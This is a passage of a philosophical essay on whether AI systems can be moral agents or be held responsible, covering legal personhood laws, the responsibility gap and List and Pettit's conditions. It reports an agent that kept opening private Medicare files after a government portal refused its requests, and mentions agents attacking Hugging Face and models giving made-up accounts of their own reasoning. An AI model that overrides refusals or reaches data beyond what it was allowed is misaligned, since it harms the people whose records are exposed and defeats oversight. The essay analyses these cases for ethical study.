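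Under other laws, AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot hold legal rights or duties of their own, such as owning property or owing a debt. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying, and generally make owners and users responsible for harm. A Missouri bill is titled the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act.

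With these laws, as in Thaler's patent cases, lawmakers are deciding who may hold a certain legal position, not what counts as an agent. Idaho's statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects in the same sentence. A horse is an agent on most views and a rock is not, yet neither is a person in Idaho. Companies are persons in every American state, even though philosophers dispute whether companies act. The Ohio bill does make a claim about minds when it calls the systems nonsentient, but passing the bill would not make that true, and its liability rules would work just as well without the claim.

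### Accountable without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system responds to its surroundings and affects them, an autonomous one can change its state without outside prompting, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system qualifies depends on which of its features we choose to observe. A program that seems to learn when we watch only its moves may look like a fixed procedure to someone who can read the code.

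Floridi and Sanders call such an agent a moral agent if it can cause moral good or harm, even if it has no mind. They avoid absurdity by separating accountability from responsibility, which people usually treat as the same thing. The agent is *accountable* because it is the source of the harm, but it is not *responsible*, because responsibility requires things like intentions. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing walker. We rightly identify the dog as the source of something good, but it deserves no moral credit because to the dog the search is a game.

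This has a practical advantage. If an agent is opening files on a government portal, it makes sense to stop it first and ask later who was to blame, and to stop it we need only know where the harm is coming from. Floridi and Sanders also worry that people who insist on finding a guilty person will either overlook harms that are nobody's fault or blame somebody unfairly.

But their word "accountable" is misleading, because they apply it to a source of harm, whereas an accountable person is someone we can call on to explain. Their mindless agent meets a fairly strong version of the causal condition but does not meet the accountability condition at all, since nobody expects it to answer. In 2006 Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of technology, raised a related worry. She thinks that calling computer systems moral agents distracts attention from their designers, though she accepts that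 the systems matter morally because their designers' intentions are built into them. Moffatt's case suggests how this could happen. Declaring the chatbot accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense would have been harmless in itself, but Air Canada could have quoted Rivers's words to deny its own responsibility.

### Does blame require consciousness?

Kenneth Einar Himma, an American philosopher, thinks that a moral agent must be conscious, meaning it has experiences such as pain. In a 2009 paper he argues that a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong, and that both abilities require consciousness. Someone deliberating about whether to lie is aware of the options, and Himma doubts that anything could deliberate without awareness. He adds that we hold moral agents to account with praise, blame, reward and punishment, and that it makes no sense to punish something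 for which nothing can be unpleasant.

The acquittal of Parks, the sleepwalker, doesn't tell us whether we could blame a machine that has no experiences. The case seems to support Himma, since nobody blamed Parks and the obvious explanation is that he was not conscious. But Ned Block distinguishes two kinds of consciousness, having experiences and having information available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Parks may have lacked both. He could not use what he knew about his mother-in-law to stop himself, and that alone would be enough to excuse him, even if he was having experiences that night. A machine might have information available in this way without having any experiences.

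Companies are also a problem for Himma, since nobody thinks that P&O felt anything. He can reply that only the managers were really to blame and that blaming the company is a useful fiction. That reply is consistent, but it means rejecting List and Pettit's view of the ferry disaster. His argument about punishment is the more convincing of the two, because it does not require us to know whether something could deliberate without being conscious.

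If Himma is right, whether a machine can be a moral agent depends on whether it can be conscious, and we have no agreed way to find that out. This is not an objection to Himma's view, because we might be unable to tell whether some machines are to blame.

### A harm with nobody to blame

If the machine cannot be to blame, we naturally turn to the people behind it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that blaming them may be unfair when the machine learns, because it acquires behaviour that no one chose.

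1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person can predict and control it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control what some learning machines will do.
3. So it is not fair to hold any person responsible for what those machines do.
4. The machines cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

In the best-known example of the problem, from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the system sometimes chose its own targets. The officer who sent the aircraft did not order this attack and could not have predicted it. The machine cannot suffer, so Sparrow thinks we cannot punish it. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a war can be fought justly only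 if someone can answer for the deaths.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is its first step. A person can be responsible for a harm without having been able to predict or control the particular event, provided they controlled the risk. Decina could not predict his seizure or control the car during it, but he knew the risk and chose to drive. Knowing that you cannot predict a machine is likewise a reason to test it, limit what it can reach, or leave it switched off. Rivers reasoned this way about Air Canada, asking whether the company had taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, not whether anyone there could have foreseen that particular sentence about 90 days.

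Sparrow compares programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their grown-up children do. But we stop holding parents responsible when their children are old enough to answer for themselves and the parents no longer have the right to control them. A company keeps both the right and the power to switch its model off. If the model can't answer for itself, there is more reason to expect the company to answer for it.

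This reply closes most of the gap. It leaves cases in which everyone took proper care and the machine still did harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Nobody is to blame then, just as nobody is to blame when a healthy driver has an unexpected stroke at the wheel. We can still make somebody pay. In many legal systems, a person who keeps a tiger must compensate anyone it injures, however strong the cage was, because the keeper brought the danger into the neighbourhood. Sparrow could object that money does not satisfy the demand for justice when soldiers die trying to surrender. He would be right, and this is a good argument for his conclusion that some decisions should be kept away from such machines.

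Gaps of this kind also tend to shrink. When the agent opened the Medicare files in June 2026, OpenAI's agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That attack came in July and led to the review in which OpenAI found the Australian incident. Information Age reports that the agent ran without the usual safeguards of public models, so somebody presumably decided this was acceptable. How bad that decision was depends on what they knew at the time, which has not been made public. Anyone who made the same decision in October would have much less of an excuse.

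### A language model and List and Pettit's conditions

The gap would also close if the model itself were fit to be held responsible. List and Pettit devised their three conditions for responsibility with people and companies in mind, but the conditions do not mention consciousness, so a model is more likely to meet them than Himma's, which require it.

The Medicare agent's situation was normatively significant because, when the portal refused its requests, it could have stopped and reported that the figures were not available, which would have been better than what it did. It is more doubtful whether the agent faced a *choice* between the two. On Christian List's own view of free will, it did if we can explain its behaviour well only by supposing that it had options.

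Judgemental capacity is harder to assess. A current language model can write a sound paragraph on why one should not open other people's files, and might do so while opening them. We would call a person who did this a hypocrite and blame him more, because he plainly understood why it was wrong. Keshet would deny that the model understood anything, since on his view its sentences mean nothing to it. A less demanding test would be whether the model applies the judgement to new cases and revises it for good reasons. A model might pass this test with one wording of a case and fail it with another, which would suggest that it has the capacity, though an unreliable one.

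We can test the third condition, relevant control, by experiment. Engineers could give the same model access to a copy of the portal, tell it that the files are private, and see whether it stops. If it does, its behaviour depends on the consideration that should have guided it. If it carries on whatever they tell it, it lacks the control the condition requires, and the engineers should not have connected it to the internet.

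A language model does not clearly fail any of the three conditions, though it doesn't clearly meet the second. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai suggests that testing a model this way is a mistake. She distinguishes a mechanistic view of agency, which AI researchers commonly take for granted, from a volitional view, on which AI systems are not ethical agents. She concludes that where ethics is at stake, we should see an AI system as the outcome of political processes and not as an agent. Her advice rightly directs attention to the people who decided what to build and whom to consult. But the outcome of a political process can also be an agent. Parliament created the legal form of the limited company, for example, and List and Pettit still argue that companies act.

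A more serious doubt is whether the conditions are enough. They cover when something is fit to be held responsible, but not how we would then hold it responsible. This hardly matters with people and companies, because we already know how to demand an explanation or a payment from them.

### What a machine could answer with

Answering for something has several parts, and the Medicare incident shows who took on each of them.

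| Part of answering | Who did it | Could the agent have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what happened | OpenAI's staff, from their records | In part, but its explanation might be made up |
| Admitting fault | Jason Kwon | It could write the words |
| Making amends | Nobody, so far | Not with anything of its own |
| Undergoing a penalty | Nobody, so far | Only if something can be bad for it |
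| Doing better next time | OpenAI, which announced new measures | Yes, if engineers retrain it or it remembers the correction |

A model can come closest on the first and last of these. Rivers's own decision contains two ten-dollar errors. By the figures he gives, the tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, not $1,630.36, and one of the reduced fares should have been $464.23, not $474.23, so Moffatt was entitled to $670.88. If someone had shown Rivers the sums, he could have seen the mistakes, explained them and corrected them. A language model that had made the same mistakes could also recheck the sums, and it would probably apologize. This is part of being answerable, and a thermostat can do none of it. But Lindsey's experiments with inserted words showed that a model's explanation may have little to do with what happened inside it.

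Making amends is different, because it means giving up something of one's own. A chatbot with the power to issue refunds could have sent Moffatt the money, but the money would have been Air Canada's. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea the following year. Parliament had also discussed insurance and compensation funds. A fund could compensate victims, but manufacturers or owners would have to pay into it, and once it was empty they would have a reason to tell victims to claim from the robot instead.

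Companies raise the same worry. Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly complained that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. Limited liability also lets shareholders keep their houses when the company cannot pay its debts. But a fine frustrates something the company is organised to pursue, and it gives managers a reason to run the company differently. A fine on a chatbot does neither. If engineers built a program to earn money, plan ahead and protect its balance, a fine could change what it did and could reasonably be called a penalty, though being able to fine it would be a strange reason to build it.

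Floridi and Sanders write that we can respond to an artificial agent that does harm by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it from the network, or deleting it without keeping a copy. They present these measures as counterparts of the ways we censure people. The measures are sensible, but we take much the same ones against a car with faulty brakes. According to Hart, punishment must involve pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant, and it must be for an offence. People find deletion unpleasant to imagine, but we don't know whether it is unpleasant for a model, just as we don't know whether a threat to delete the model would be duress. If nothing is bad for the model, deleting it protects the public without punishing anyone.

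Training looks more like punishment, because engineers use low scores to make unwanted behaviour less likely, but they do not tell the model what it did wrong or let it object to the change in its settings. A judge who fines a company for a death does explain what it did wrong, and its managers can dispute her account of the facts. The company using the model could give it a similar chance to respond by showing it the record, hearing its reply and letting it remember the exchange, as parents do with a child who cannot yet fully explain herself. This might make the model behave better, but the danger is that the company, which would run the hearing, would gain a scapegoat in the meantime.

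It is also unclear what we would be punishing. By the time Kwon apologised in October, the run in which the agent opened the files had been over for more than three months. The model it ran on can work on thousands of tasks at once, and most of those runs never accessed the portal. If OpenAI had deleted the model then, it would have ended only runs that had not opened the files.
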